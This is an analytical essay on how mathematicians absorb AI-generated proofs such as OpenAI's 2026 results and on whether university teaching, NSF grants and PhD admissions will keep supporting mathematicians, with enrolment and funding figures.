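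Experts moved even faster on non-sofic groups, one of OpenAI's ten August results. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as anyone likes. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic. In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) says he saw an early version of OpenAI's proof on 31 July and worked through it with two colleagues. On the evening of 1 August, the day of the announcement, he posted a different construction. Apart from OpenAI's main criterion, it needed only facts he had already known two days earlier. Six other mathematicians then sent him corrections and improvements. He says they could do so only because his paper, unlike OpenAI's, gave a name and an email address.

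Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose work in 2016 and 2019 had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's proof, posted a more robust construction on 7 August, using a theorem that had already been circulating for a month. OpenAI initially said there had been no progress on the problem for a decade, but withdrew the claim on 3 August. Thom told The Washington Post that the concepts had emerged from "the engagement of humans with the proof", not yet from the AI. By October, *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (Ersoy, 2026) had combined later work by Thom and a co-author with older theorems to build especially strange non-sofic groups.

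### Is absorption fast only where experts already exist?

In all three cases, people had a working explanation within a week, so "years" is wrong for the first stages of understanding. Each proof also reached people who had spent their careers on the mathematics it used. Fournier-Facio thinks that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved OpenAI's key proposition, but might never have thought to state it. Once they had read the statement, they had little left to learn.

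Timothy Gowers, who also co-wrote the unit distance paper, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guesses that the list for the unit distance result is fairly short, beginning with "Look for a counterexample". Gowers was asking how hard a proof is to find, but his measure may work even better for how hard it is to understand, because everybody has the hints after the announcement. However, the hints help only experts in the right field. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

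The three results are also all counterexamples, which limits what anyone can infer from them. People can examine a single counterexample from many angles, but they may not be able to do the same with a long proof that something holds in every case. For example, Avigad and colleagues call the ordinary-language proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "mostly incomprehensible", although the check in Lean leaves little doubt that it is right.

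None of these AI proofs is old enough to have taken years to understand, since OpenAI announced the unit distance result less than seven months ago, so the evidence that understanding takes years comes from proofs that people found. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional shapes, in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003. Other mathematicians published full accounts of it in 2006, although there had been experts in his main technique for two decades. Simplifying a proof can take longer. Three mathematicians proved the best known upper limit on unit distances in 1984, and Alon and colleagues mention several simpler proofs that others found over the following years.

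Expertise therefore seems necessary to absorb a result quickly, but not sufficient. Perelman's readers had it but faced a long, compressed argument, while readers of the Jacobian counterexample had only three polynomials to examine.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

In October, OpenAI released results faster than experts could gather to study them. Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results, about a fifth, are counterexamples, so most of the release is unlike the three results that people absorbed quickly.

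About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated an argument there and a construction that two other manuscripts used. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. But papers in the release also depend on one another in more serious ways. The 62-page answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same day.

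People have digested some of it. The most striking paper ran to 199 pages and showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are spaced, are absent from a strip of the region where they might have been. Someone outside OpenAI replicated the formal proof, and Leech and colleagues could already point to a follow-up paper. On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the zeros in question on a single line. A number theorist who had started reading the 199 pages on the day of the release had six weeks before this proof superseded the main theorem about the zeta function. The methods may still be worth studying, but being overtaken so quickly would discourage most readers.

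Even checking has lagged for much of the rest. Five weeks after the release, Xena noted that for many of the papers, nobody had yet run the basic tests that show what the Lean code establishes. The tests are not especially hard, and Xena expected the papers to pass, but people hadn't got round to running them.

Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI accepts part of the responsibility in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promising to improve the exposition in future releases and to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results.

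OpenAI says that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so all 372 results took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours. If one expert needed six months to absorb each result, which is only an assumption, absorbing all of them would take 186 person-years.

**Illustration: expert time to absorb 372 results, under different assumptions**

| Assumed time per result | Total |
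|---|---|
| Two weeks | about 14 person-years |
| Six months | 186 person-years |
| Two years | 744 person-years |

The 1,100 hours exclude failed attempts. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model took three hours, the machine time comes to about 12,000 hours, which is still far less than the human total. The human figure may be too high, because not every result merits an expert's time. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on a list of what AI models consider the 500 leading open problems, and at six months each those would take 45 person-years. But mathematicians in different fields are not interchangeable. A group theorist cannot use a free semester to absorb a theorem about fluid flow, and a narrow specialism may have only a handful of people able to read a new result.

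### Why digestion goes unrewarded

Those people would also need a reason to spend the time, and David Bessis thinks mathematics offers them very little incentive. In what he calls the "theorem economy", mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining other people's work counts against them, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. He quotes the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy: "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds."

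Bessis concedes that the system used to work. The concepts that make mathematics intelligible are hard to grade, while a theorem is either proved or not. People could seldom settle a big conjecture without inventing good concepts, so a proof was evidence of good concepts. In his own career, the theorem earned him more recognition than the concepts behind it. He thinks his most innovative paper is one he never submitted to a journal, and its value lay in its definitions. He made his reputation by later using one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

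A proof no longer certifies that someone has found a useful concept, because an AI model can settle a conjecture without producing any concept that a person can use. An AI company can also take the credit for a result and leave the cleanup to others. In February the start-up Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, producing 200,000 lines of Lean code. Other people had been working on the same project for years, and Bessis argues that once the company had claimed the first formalisation, nobody would earn any credit for cleaning up the code.

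What happened next both supports and complicates his argument. According to Avigad and colleagues, the original team carried on with the 8-dimensional case anyway. They found that repairing the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and started again, with plenty of help from AI. So some people will do this work for little credit, at least when they have already put years into a project.

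Tao and Speyer also volunteered to explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and did so within four days, though neither could take credit for finding it. But it was the most talked-about result of the summer, so a good explanation was sure to find readers. An explanation of the two-hundredth paper in the October release would have far fewer. Journals offer some reward as well. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals have accepted proofs by Axiom's AI, accompanied by articles that people wrote. But those articles presented new theorems, and it is harder to find a journal that will publish an explanation of a theorem announced a year earlier.

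Mathematicians can leave a field when answers come faster than explanations, as happened with Thurston's work on foliations. Understanding AI attributes the exodus to Thurston being far better at proving the theorems than at communicating the ideas behind them. He had assumed that other people mainly wanted the answers, but he came to think that they wanted to understand them for themselves.

Something similar may be starting in formal mathematics. After Math Inc's announcement, Patrick Massot, an expert in the field, warned that AI companies would turn it into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose "less shiny projects". Thurston's colleagues had given one another much the same advice about foliations. By contrast, people have so far moved into the study of non-sofic groups. This may be because Thom quickly explained the key ideas of OpenAI's proof publicly on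 MathOverflow, and because the result left questions that people could answer with ordinary tools. But it is early to judge, since it took a couple of years for people to leave foliations.

### Could AI explain its own proofs?

All of this assumes that explanation remains a human job. If models learned to explain as well as they prove, the six months in the illustration might shrink to weeks, and it would matter less that nobody rewards mathematicians for exposition.

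In August, AI models were not yet good at explaining proofs. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who had helped write the human version of the unit distance proof, told The Washington Post that top models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones. She thought they could not quite tell which parts were difficult. This is a more serious fault than clumsy prose, because readers mostly need help finding the difficult parts.

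Models that proved much harder theorems in the autumn did not obviously explain their proofs better. Avigad and colleagues, seven experts in formal proof who are generally optimistic about AI, found most of OpenAI's October write-ups "impenetrable". They praised the company's unit distance work for contributing to understanding, but people had done much of the explaining in it. Even the "AI proof" that the nine mathematicians started from had already been edited by people, who used Codex to improve its exposition.

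Before *Thompson's groups are sofic* (2026) was published, its first author obtained a proof for one of these groups from ChatGPT 6 Astra in a single long session on 6 October. The proof relied on explicit calculation and gave no control over how good the finite approximations were. The human authors then developed a stronger argument from the same starting point and published that instead. They used the model again for illustrations and proofreading.

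Some evidence suggests that AI can help explain proofs. Willison noted that OpenAI's August results came with a model-written document reconstructing how each proof came together, which is more than many human authors provide. Claude helped Gao write a paper that explains the tangent-line idea clearly, though the main idea and framework were his. And a company that releases 722 manuscripts at once has not put readers first, so the October papers may reflect its priorities more than how well its model could explain a proof if asked. Wood's and Avigad's verdicts are also impressions. A fairer test would give some readers an AI's account of a proof and others a human's, then check who could rebuild the argument a month later.

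Progress so far favours the objection. Models now do research mathematics, which people said they never would, and they may well learn to explain it clearly before long. But even a perfect explanation would take time to learn from. Calculus has had good textbooks for generations, and students still take a year or more to learn it. Better writing could cut the October backlog from 186 person-years towards 14, but somebody would still have to spend those years reading, and most of the people able to do it are paid by universities.

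## Why might universities stop paying for mathematicians, and why might they not?

Very few mathematicians are employed solely to understand other people's proofs. Universities hire them to teach, win grants and add to the institution's reputation, and mathematicians read proofs in the time left over. So if a university lost just one of these reasons to hire them, that reading could stop, even if the university still valued understanding.

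### Where the money comes from

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) asks why academic mathematicians have jobs at all. One reason he gives is that some students enjoy the subject enough to major in it, and their parents are willing to support them. He thinks "a more substantial reason" is service teaching, in which mathematicians teach calculus, statistics and similar courses to future engineers, programmers and business graduates. The university collects tuition from those students and, if it is public, also receives state money.

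Most teaching in American mathematics departments is service teaching. The Conference Board of the Mathematical Sciences (CBMS) counted about 2.2 million enrolments in mathematics courses at four-year mathematics departments in autumn 2015. Advanced courses had 154,000 of them, or 7%, while calculus-level courses had 807,000, introductory courses such as college algebra had a million, and courses below college level had 253,000. Some of the calculus students were future mathematicians, so the share of service teaching is a little below 93%.

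Research money comes from other sources. The figures below are the official ones, from *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The humanities are included because several people expect mathematics to end up with funding like theirs.

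**Research spending at US universities, fiscal year 2024, in millions of dollars**

| Source | Mathematics and statistics | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 727 (62%) | 70 (8%) |
| Universities' own funds | 326 (28%) | 654 (71%) |
| Nonprofit organisations | 55 (5%) | 117 (13%) |
| State and local government | 34 (3%) | 24 (3%) |
| Business | 12 (1%) | 20 (2%) |
| Other | 9 (1%) | 41 (4%) |
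| Total | 1,165 | 926 |

It is hard to tell from these figures how much money comes from endowments and donors. Gifts that donors earmark for research generally count as "other", while unrestricted gifts count as the universities' own funds.

A professor's ordinary salary is mostly missing from the total too. NSF's survey form, the *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, requires universities to leave out "estimated research time", along with time budgeted for instruction but spent on research. So a professor with no grant who teaches three days a week and works on a conjecture for the other two may add nothing to the total. Universities pay for a great deal of pure mathematics this way, and Olson's fear is largely about losing this research time.

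### If theorems become cheap

The simplest reason universities might cut funding for mathematicians is that AI could cost less. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, most of them in the United States, for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc at 40,000 a year and 2,000 worth of tokens for a professor, while AI companies insisted that the tokens were just as good. "I have no faith in admin to make the right decision," the respondent wrote. The survey was informal, and its organisers warn against generalising from it, but several other respondents also expected administrators or funders to use AI as a reason to spend less.

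Universities have never needed to employ mathematicians to get proofs. Mathematicians publish their results, and a university with no mathematicians could read all of them. Universities hire mathematicians for other reasons, which cheaper proofs leave largely unchanged. This weakens the argument that universities will stop paying mathematicians once they can get proofs elsewhere.

Postdocs are in a weaker position. They hold short research posts, often paid from grants, and the funders do expect results for their money. If cheaper results from AI reduce funding for any mathematicians, postdocs would probably be affected first, while they are still learning how to judge and explain mathematics.

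A funder might also doubt that the tokens are just as good. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a published conversation between two mathematicians, Alex Kontorovich compares a store of theorems that no person understands to thousands of moving stories that no person ever reads, and asks who "would pay the electric bill?" Thomas Koberda replies that another AI might use the unread theorems to develop technology that people do want, and then somebody would gladly pay. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist writing on Windows on Theory, gives a more practical reason for caution. Pure research becomes useful so slowly and unpredictably that nobody could soon verify that an artificial community of scholars was producing the same value as a human one. A government that replaced one with the other might not learn for decades that it had made a mistake.

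### If students learn from AI

Teaching pays for so many mathematicians' posts that a fall in demand for it would do more damage than AI's ability to produce theorems. Avigad notes that students can already use AI to do the kind of homework mathematicians have set for decades. A department can respond with exams in class, but then it trains students without the tools they will use at work. Engineers will be expected to solve problems with AI, he argues, and if mathematics courses don't teach them how, "engineering departments won't need our courses". He does not expect demand to disappear suddenly, but thinks it would be hard to recover.

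Students might also keep learning calculus but from an AI tutor, so a university would need fewer people to teach it. Koberda mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing large parts of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not go ahead. Kontorovich wonders why anybody would pay Chicago's tuition to learn French from a chatbot.

Kontorovich expects most people who want to learn deep mathematics to choose human company, even if AI tutors are already better, more patient and more knowledgeable than any human teacher. His main evidence is the pandemic, when real teachers taught millions of children through screens and most of the children hated it. He also cites the disappointing record of massive open online courses. Koberda is less sure, and asks why a sufficiently capable AI could not become better company than most people.

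Even if Kontorovich is right, his argument covers only the teaching of people who want to learn deep mathematics. Most of the enrolments that CBMS counted were in courses that people take as preparation for something else. An engineering student, for example, takes calculus because the engineering department requires it. Whether the student prefers human teachers matters less than whether the department keeps the requirement and whether the university thinks a tutor program and a few assistants could teach the course.

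So far, enrolments don't suggest that students are giving up mathematics courses because of chatbots. The University of California's *Adapting introductory math instruction at UC* reports that the university's enrolments in introductory mathematics grew between 2019–20 and 2024–25, and that larger first-year classes explain only part of the growth. But these figures cover a single university system, ChatGPT appeared only partway through the fourth of the six academic years, and the period ended before AI could do research mathematics.

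National enrolments fell earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The 2025 CBMS Survey*, Bressoud reports that four-year departments lost a fifth or more of their enrolments across the board between 2015 and 2021. COVID may explain some of this, and many departments had passed their most basic courses to two-year colleges. Enrolments rose only in mathematical modelling, linear algebra and vector analysis, which are all useful in many other subjects. This mildly supports Avigad's hope that mathematicians can keep their place in an engineer's education by teaching what engineers need.

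A loss of students can also lead to cuts that drive more students away. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), an essay for students, describes administrators taking resources from departments that score badly on some easily computed measure. Fewer students then choose those subjects, which seems to justify further cuts. Mathematics departments have long felt safe from this cycle because they could claim that their subject was extremely useful and their graduates could earn a lot. The essay warns that this claim is less convincing now that AI may be able to do almost anything the students learn to do.

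A university that loses its mathematics majors would still have many engineering students who need calculus, which gives the mathematics department some protection. But the university might then ask whether its calculus teachers need to be researchers.

### If prestige moves to companies

A mathematics department used to gain prestige when one of its members solved a famous problem. In 2026, much of that prestige went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and some mathematicians moved to those companies. A donor who once endowed a chair hoping to be associated with great discoveries might now wonder whether such discoveries will still happen at universities.

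Universities mainly compete with one another, though. A student can choose between Toronto and Rutgers but can't take a degree at OpenAI, so a department needs to look better than other departments, which it can do even if a company proves more theorems than any of them. Kontorovich predicts that, because of this competition, universities that keep investing in mathematics will do better over the years than those that cut it, and departments that hire for the wrong reasons will slip down the rankings.

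AI companies could also become patrons of mathematicians. Barak notes that scholars lived for centuries on the support of the powerful, with Archimedes advising King Hiero II and the Medici supporting Galileo. States began to pay people for pure research only after royal academies and research universities emerged, from the seventeenth century onwards. He reasons that since the way scholars are supported has changed before, it can change again. But businesses funded only about 1% of the research that American universities recorded in mathematics and statistics in fiscal year 2024, though most of that year came before AI companies took much interest in research mathematics. AI companies may also prefer to fund some questions over others.

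### If grants move to computing

Mathematicians get most of their grants from the U.S. federal government, where they have depended on one agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF once provided 64% of federal support for basic research in mathematics at universities, according to its *Funding and Support Descriptions*, a web page archived in 2018. A change in NSF's priorities therefore affects nearly everyone in the field.

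NSF has changed its priorities in the direction people fear. NSF's *Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences (MPS)*, the budget document for the part of the agency that funds mathematics, lists "AI for Sciences" first among the three areas it highlights for fiscal year 2026. The White House seems sympathetic to larger changes. Two of the people Understanding AI interviewed pointed to a White House report that argued for redirecting money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

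Funding for AI can still go to mathematicians, though it may pay for different work. Avigad's institute, which helps mathematicians adopt computer-aided reasoning, is an NSF project that opened in 2025 despite the agency's tight budget. A mathematician who wins a grant to build formal libraries keeps a job but has less time for earlier research questions.

The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut NSF's funding for research in computer and information science and engineering from $852 million to $345 million, according to NCSES's *Federal budget authority for General science and basic research (251) R&D*. That cut also doesn't fit a simple shift of money to computing, and it seems unlikely from an administration that wanted to replace mathematicians with computers. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* describes how NSF money for mathematics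 was already disappearing for other reasons.

Kontorovich thinks mathematics would be fine even if every outside grant vanished, including those from industry and philanthropy, because students would pay to learn it. Koberda is less certain. According to official figures, without outside grants American universities would lose about 70% of the research money they record in mathematics. Professors would keep their salaries and offices, but there would be far fewer postdocs and workshops, and professors' research time would depend on how much their university asked them to teach.

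### How a department could lose its research and keep its courses

In a hypothetical department of thirty professors, each spends 40% of the week on teaching, 40% on research and 20% on administration. Together they do as much teaching as twelve people teaching full-time, and as much research as twelve full-time researchers.

Now the dean decides that AI has made research quicker, so professors need less time for it. Teaching rises to 60% of each professor's week and research falls to 20%. Twenty professors can then do the teaching that thirty did before, because 60% of twenty is twelve full-time equivalents, the same as before. The university therefore doesn't replace the next ten who retire. It doesn't cancel courses, close the department or fire anyone. Students may notice no difference, but research has fallen from twelve full-time equivalents to four.

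The university now employs a third fewer professors but produces two thirds less research, because there are fewer people and each has less time for it. Under milder changes, research also falls by a larger share than the number of professors.

**Illustration: one invented department under four arrangements**

| Arrangement | Professors | Lecturers | Teaching (full-time equivalents) | Research (full-time equivalents) |
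|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Professors teach 50% and research 30% | 24 | 0 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Professors teach 60% and research 20% | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Lecturers who do no research replace ten professors | 20 | 5 | 12 | 8 |

In the last row, the remaining professors work as they did before, and the university hires five lecturers who spend 80% of their time teaching. Of the three changes, this is the closest to what American departments have been doing. Bressoud's *Selected Data from the 2021 CBMS Survey, Part I* shows that the number of full-time mathematics staff grew between 2015 and 2021, even though enrolments fell. Almost all of the growth was in posts outside the tenure system, which gives professors permanent jobs. Departments were therefore adding staff but few professors before AI could have been the reason. Some of the added posts were for postdocs,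 who do research, so the figures don't show how much research time departments lost or gained.

These changes might barely affect the official research figures. The survey never included most of the eight full-time equivalents lost in the harshest case, because the university paid for them as part of ordinary salaries. The lost research would show up only if the professors also won fewer grants.

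The dean has reasons to hesitate. Good researchers with offers from elsewhere would leave a department that doubled their ratio of teaching to research, let alone tripled it. Those who stayed would bring in fewer grants, which help pay for the university's overheads. Famous departments would lose the most, because they have star researchers and large grants. A small public university with few grants risks much less, so a dean there could make this decision most easily.

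### What people expect to happen

Mathematicians who expect their profession to survive disagree about why it will. In August, Schneier and his co-author Kasra Rafi based their optimism on AI's weakness at building new theory, and called its results so far "relatively low-hanging fruit". At the time, Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was still an attempt.

The phrase does not fit the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs that followed, and mathematicians can no longer defend their salaries by saying that they prove harder theorems than AI does. It is less clear whether AI has learned to build theories of the kind Schneier and Rafi meant. The Lean code of the Riemann proof could contain a new, unnamed concept that no one has noticed. Schneier and Rafi expected AI to overcome this weakness before long, so the events of the autumn made their description of AI out of date but did less to undermine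 their forecast.

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects mathematicians to keep moving to the work that remains. They will invent theories and frameworks while AI handles the technical details. As AI gets stronger, he told Understanding AI, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg made the same argument in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Many calculations that once counted as research now count as mere arithmetic, but mathematicians still have jobs. If machines took over much of today's research too, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation,'" he wrote.

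History supports the optimists so far, since computers took over a great deal of mathematical labour in the twentieth century without emptying mathematics departments. But Ellenberg compared this to action heroes outrunning a fireball, which implies that mathematicians have to keep ahead of the machines. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the same honour as Deng, does not share his optimism. He observes that people said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would never do research mathematics, and he sees no reason to assume that theory-building will remain beyond it. Mathematicians can also redefine their work, but a dean or a funding agency has to agree that the new work is worth a salary, and may find it hard to tell what has been proved or how good it is.

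Barak says that education has long been one of mathematicians' main occupations and "will be as important as ever", all the more so if people want to keep control of their future as AI becomes more powerful. This argument holds up better than Schneier and Rafi's or Deng's, because it doesn't require people to be better than AI at any part of research. But Barak's forecast would also be true of the invented department, where everyone still teaches but most of the research has gone. Barak himself notes that medieval universities mainly taught, while scholars found the money for their research elsewhere. Olson could therefore be right that mathematicians will lose research time, even if they keep their jobs as Barak expects.

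Some people expect universities to hire more mathematicians. Kontorovich is "extremely optimistic" and foresees plentiful new mathematics that people will have to digest, understand and combine. As Koberda understands the argument, if AI lets each person understand and use much more mathematics, total demand for experts might grow even as each task takes less labour. Kontorovich concedes that this depends on how much more mathematics people want. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues found it equally plausible that AI would raise or lower the demand for mathematicians. But about 70% of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's October release.

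### Funding like the humanities

Others think mathematics departments will survive as history and philosophy departments do. Morning Coffee's *What Is the Future of Mathematics?* (2026), written by someone who loves mathematics but is not a mathematician, predicts that universities will come to treat the subject as a human art and fund it as one. In the comments on the Understanding AI article, one person suggested that mathematics might become more like Egyptology, which some people study because it is interesting. Another replied that the change would be traumatic, because the humanities get much less state support.

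According to official figures, the US government paid for 62% of recorded research in mathematics and statistics in fiscal year 2024, but only 7.5% of recorded research in the humanities. If it paid the lower share for mathematics and statistics too, and universities made up the difference, they would have to almost triple their contribution, from $326 million a year to about $966 million. Universities' share of research costs overall has risen from 17% in the mid-2000s to about a quarter now, according to Gowder, but nothing in that trend suggests that they would triple their spending on a single subject.

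If mathematics came to be funded like the humanities, it would be joining fields whose own support is shrinking. Morning Coffee quotes a finding that the federally funded share of humanities research fell by 61% between 2011 and 2023, compared with 11% for science and technology. Avigad also finds little comfort in comparing mathematics with music and art, since those subjects struggle for support. He writes that "we are in for a rough time" if enjoyment is the best argument mathematicians can offer for teaching their subject.

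The comparison can mislead in both directions. The humanities include history, literature, philosophy and other subjects, so their $926 million covers far more departments than mathematics and statistics do. But mathematicians also teach engineers, and applied mathematicians could go on winning grants for work that industry and government need. The commenter who predicted trauma also thought that mathematics might split, with applied mathematicians using AI to solve problems quickly and others studying its proofs in something like a humanities department. The second group would do most of the work of absorbing the proofs and would have more trouble funding it. The commenter added that if AI came to outdo people in the applied subjects as well, the usual argument for teaching calculus might no longer hold either.

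### Could universities correct a mistake?

Kontorovich expects some universities to cut mathematics, suffer for it over years or decades, and serve as a warning to the rest. He thinks that as long as each president decides separately, enough experts will remain somewhere to show what they are worth. Koberda replies that decades may be long enough for mathematicians to stop passing the subject on to a new generation, and that it would then be hard to restore. He also worries that universities, funding agencies and powerful people in technology might all reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

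Because American universities make these decisions separately, teaching would collapse only if hundreds of them made the same mistake. This protects grants much less, because so many come from one agency. Kontorovich's correction works only if students, donors and rival universities can see which departments have declined. They would notice a department closing, but if one had given up eight full-time equivalents of research to leave ten posts unfilled, it would still offer every course in its catalogue, and applicants could not easily tell.

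## Has support for mathematicians fallen, and is AI the cause?

Public support for mathematicians in the United States has fallen since early 2025, though by less than the most widely quoted figure suggests. The decline began more than a year before AI settled the unit distance problem, and the people who have explained the decline blame federal policy, visas and university deficits.

### Four figures and where they come from

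In a single paragraph for Fortune in July 2026, Roytburg reported that federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72%, that PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15%, and that George Washington University's mathematics doctorate would admit no funded students. The fourth figure in circulation is Michael Harris's claim that the country lost 200 mathematics PhDs in a year.

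The 72% figure comes from a 2025 article in Scientific American. NSF had awarded $32 million in mathematics grants by 21 May 2025, compared with an average of $113 million by the same date over the previous ten years. The figure therefore covers only new grants from one agency during part of one year. That period was unusual because NSF staff were told in April to stop making awards until further notice.

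The shortfall in May 2025 was $81 million, which is about a third of the annual budget of NSF's mathematics division, not 72% of it. *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments* (Pierson, 2025), a budget tracker from the American Statistical Association, lists a budget of about $248 million for the division in the latest year it covers. Mathematicians would have lost that third if NSF had spent normally for the rest of the year but never made up the shortfall. NSF also revoked more than $14 million it had already promised to mathematics programmes.

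A more recent count also suggests a loss of about a third. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reported on 9 September 2026, three weeks before the end of the fiscal year, that the number of new awards in the mathematical sciences was more than 30% below the 2021 to 2024 average. This counts grants rather than dollars. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that NSF had given out about as much money in total as in previous years, which could be true if it was making fewer but larger awards. In physics, however, the money had fallen further than the number of grants.

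Physics also shows why a count taken in May can mislead. It was the worst-hit subject in the 2025 snapshot, down 85%, but by September 2026 its number of grants was only about 13% below normal. The two counts measure different things in different years, so they don't show that physicists recovered most of what they had lost, but they do give a reason not to treat the 72% figure for mathematics as lasting.

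The 15% fall in PhD admissions is a sounder figure, but it covers all subjects, not just mathematics. Miller and Smith, who both work for the Association of American Universities, report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 of its members together accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, after a substantial fall the year before. The figure also counts offers, not students who enrolled, as the University of Arizona explained when it announced that its own offers had risen by 1%.

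Mathematics may have done better or worse than average. Chemistry students often depend on a professor's grant, whereas most mathematics PhD students at George Washington University earn their funding by teaching. If that is typical, a freeze on grants would harm mathematics students less than chemistry students, but a university budget deficit could harm them more.

George Washington University had such a deficit. In January 2026 it told applicants to five doctoral programmes that it would not review their applications, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The programmes were mathematics, clinical psychology, anthropology, human paleobiology and political science. A spokesperson blamed financial difficulties. Higher Ed Dive reported that the university had already frozen hiring because of an "unsustainable compounding deficit",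 and the provost's office wrote in *Actions to Address Budget Challenges* that expenses had been growing faster than revenues. Roytburg was right about autumn 2026, but the pause lasted only one year. The university's *PhD in Mathematics* page now advertises fully funded places for autumn 2027.

In 2025, Michigan State University similarly paused its doctorates in astronomy and mathematics education for a year. Amy Ralston, an associate dean, told The State News (2025) that the aim was to admit five to ten fewer students, which can be a small programme's whole intake. A modest cut in a university's admissions can therefore lead to an alarming headline about one subject.

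Harris's figure has the least evidence behind it. In a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, he wrote that the combined market value of AI-for-mathematics ventures would pay for 200 mathematics PhDs a year for the next 500 years. He chose 200 because, by his account, American universities had lost that many that year when they cut their graduate programmes. He gives no source alongside the number and doesn't explain whether he means places, offers or students. The number is believable, since a 15% cut would remove about 200 places if departments had previously offered about 1,300. But a count of first-year doctoral students from the American Mathematical Society's survey of departments would be much better evidence.

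### Which came first?

The dates rule out AI-generated proofs as the cause of the earliest cuts.

**Cuts to funding and places, beside advances in AI**

| Date | Funding and places | AI and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | NSF staff receive instructions to stop making awards | |
| 2 May 2025 | White House asks Congress to cut NSF's budget by nearly 57% | |
| Mid-2025 | | AI models solve five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
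| January 2026 | George Washington University pauses admissions to its mathematics PhD | |
| 3 April 2026 | White House proposes a cut of 54.5% for the following year | |
| 20 May 2026 | | OpenAI announces the unit distance result |
| 19 July 2026 | | Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| August 2026 | NSF plans over 30% fewer mathematics grants in fiscal year 2027 | OpenAI publishes ten results |
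| 8 September 2026 | | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result |

When the White House first proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, AI models had not yet done very well in a contest for school students. The White House said it aimed to end research on climate change, clean energy and "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences", according to Hiar (2025), in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*. Even Roytburg, writing about AI, says the cuts came before AI threatened mathematicians' work.

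The fall in admissions also came too early for the unit distance result to have caused it. Universities make most of their doctoral offers by April, so they had largely settled the numbers for autumn 2026 before the result appeared. Miller and Smith attribute the cuts to uncertain federal funding, which makes universities cautious about promising to support a student for five or six years. Some universities now let a department admit new PhD students only if it already has the money for them. Applications from Americans rose by 3%, while applications from abroad fell by 21%, a drop that Miller and Smith link partly to immigration policy. Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025) had described the same pressures in October 2025, along with students' reluctance to take on debt.

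Falling enrolment is a separate and older problem, since the drop Bressoud reported had happened by 2021. The CBMS survey for 2025 should show whether the decline continued. Its results might reflect students turning to chatbots, but they can't reflect any reaction to proofs that appeared in 2026.

AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the more recent decisions. NSF published its plans for fiscal year 2027 in August, when everyone in science policy could have read about AI's results in mathematics. But mathematicians aren't losing more than other scientists, and they should be if officials were cutting mathematics because machines could do it. Zhang reports that NSF plans to cut the number of grants by more than 30% in every field in its mathematical and physical sciences directorate except physics, which would lose 10%. In the September count, awards had fallen by half in astronomy, by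 more than 40% in materials research and by more than 30% in chemistry.

The White House did not single out mathematics in its first budget proposal either. It wanted to cut the mathematics division by 77%, to $56.8 million, but Chemistry World's *NSF chemistry funding faces 75% cut under Trump budget request* reported proposed cuts of almost the same size for chemistry and 71% for materials research.

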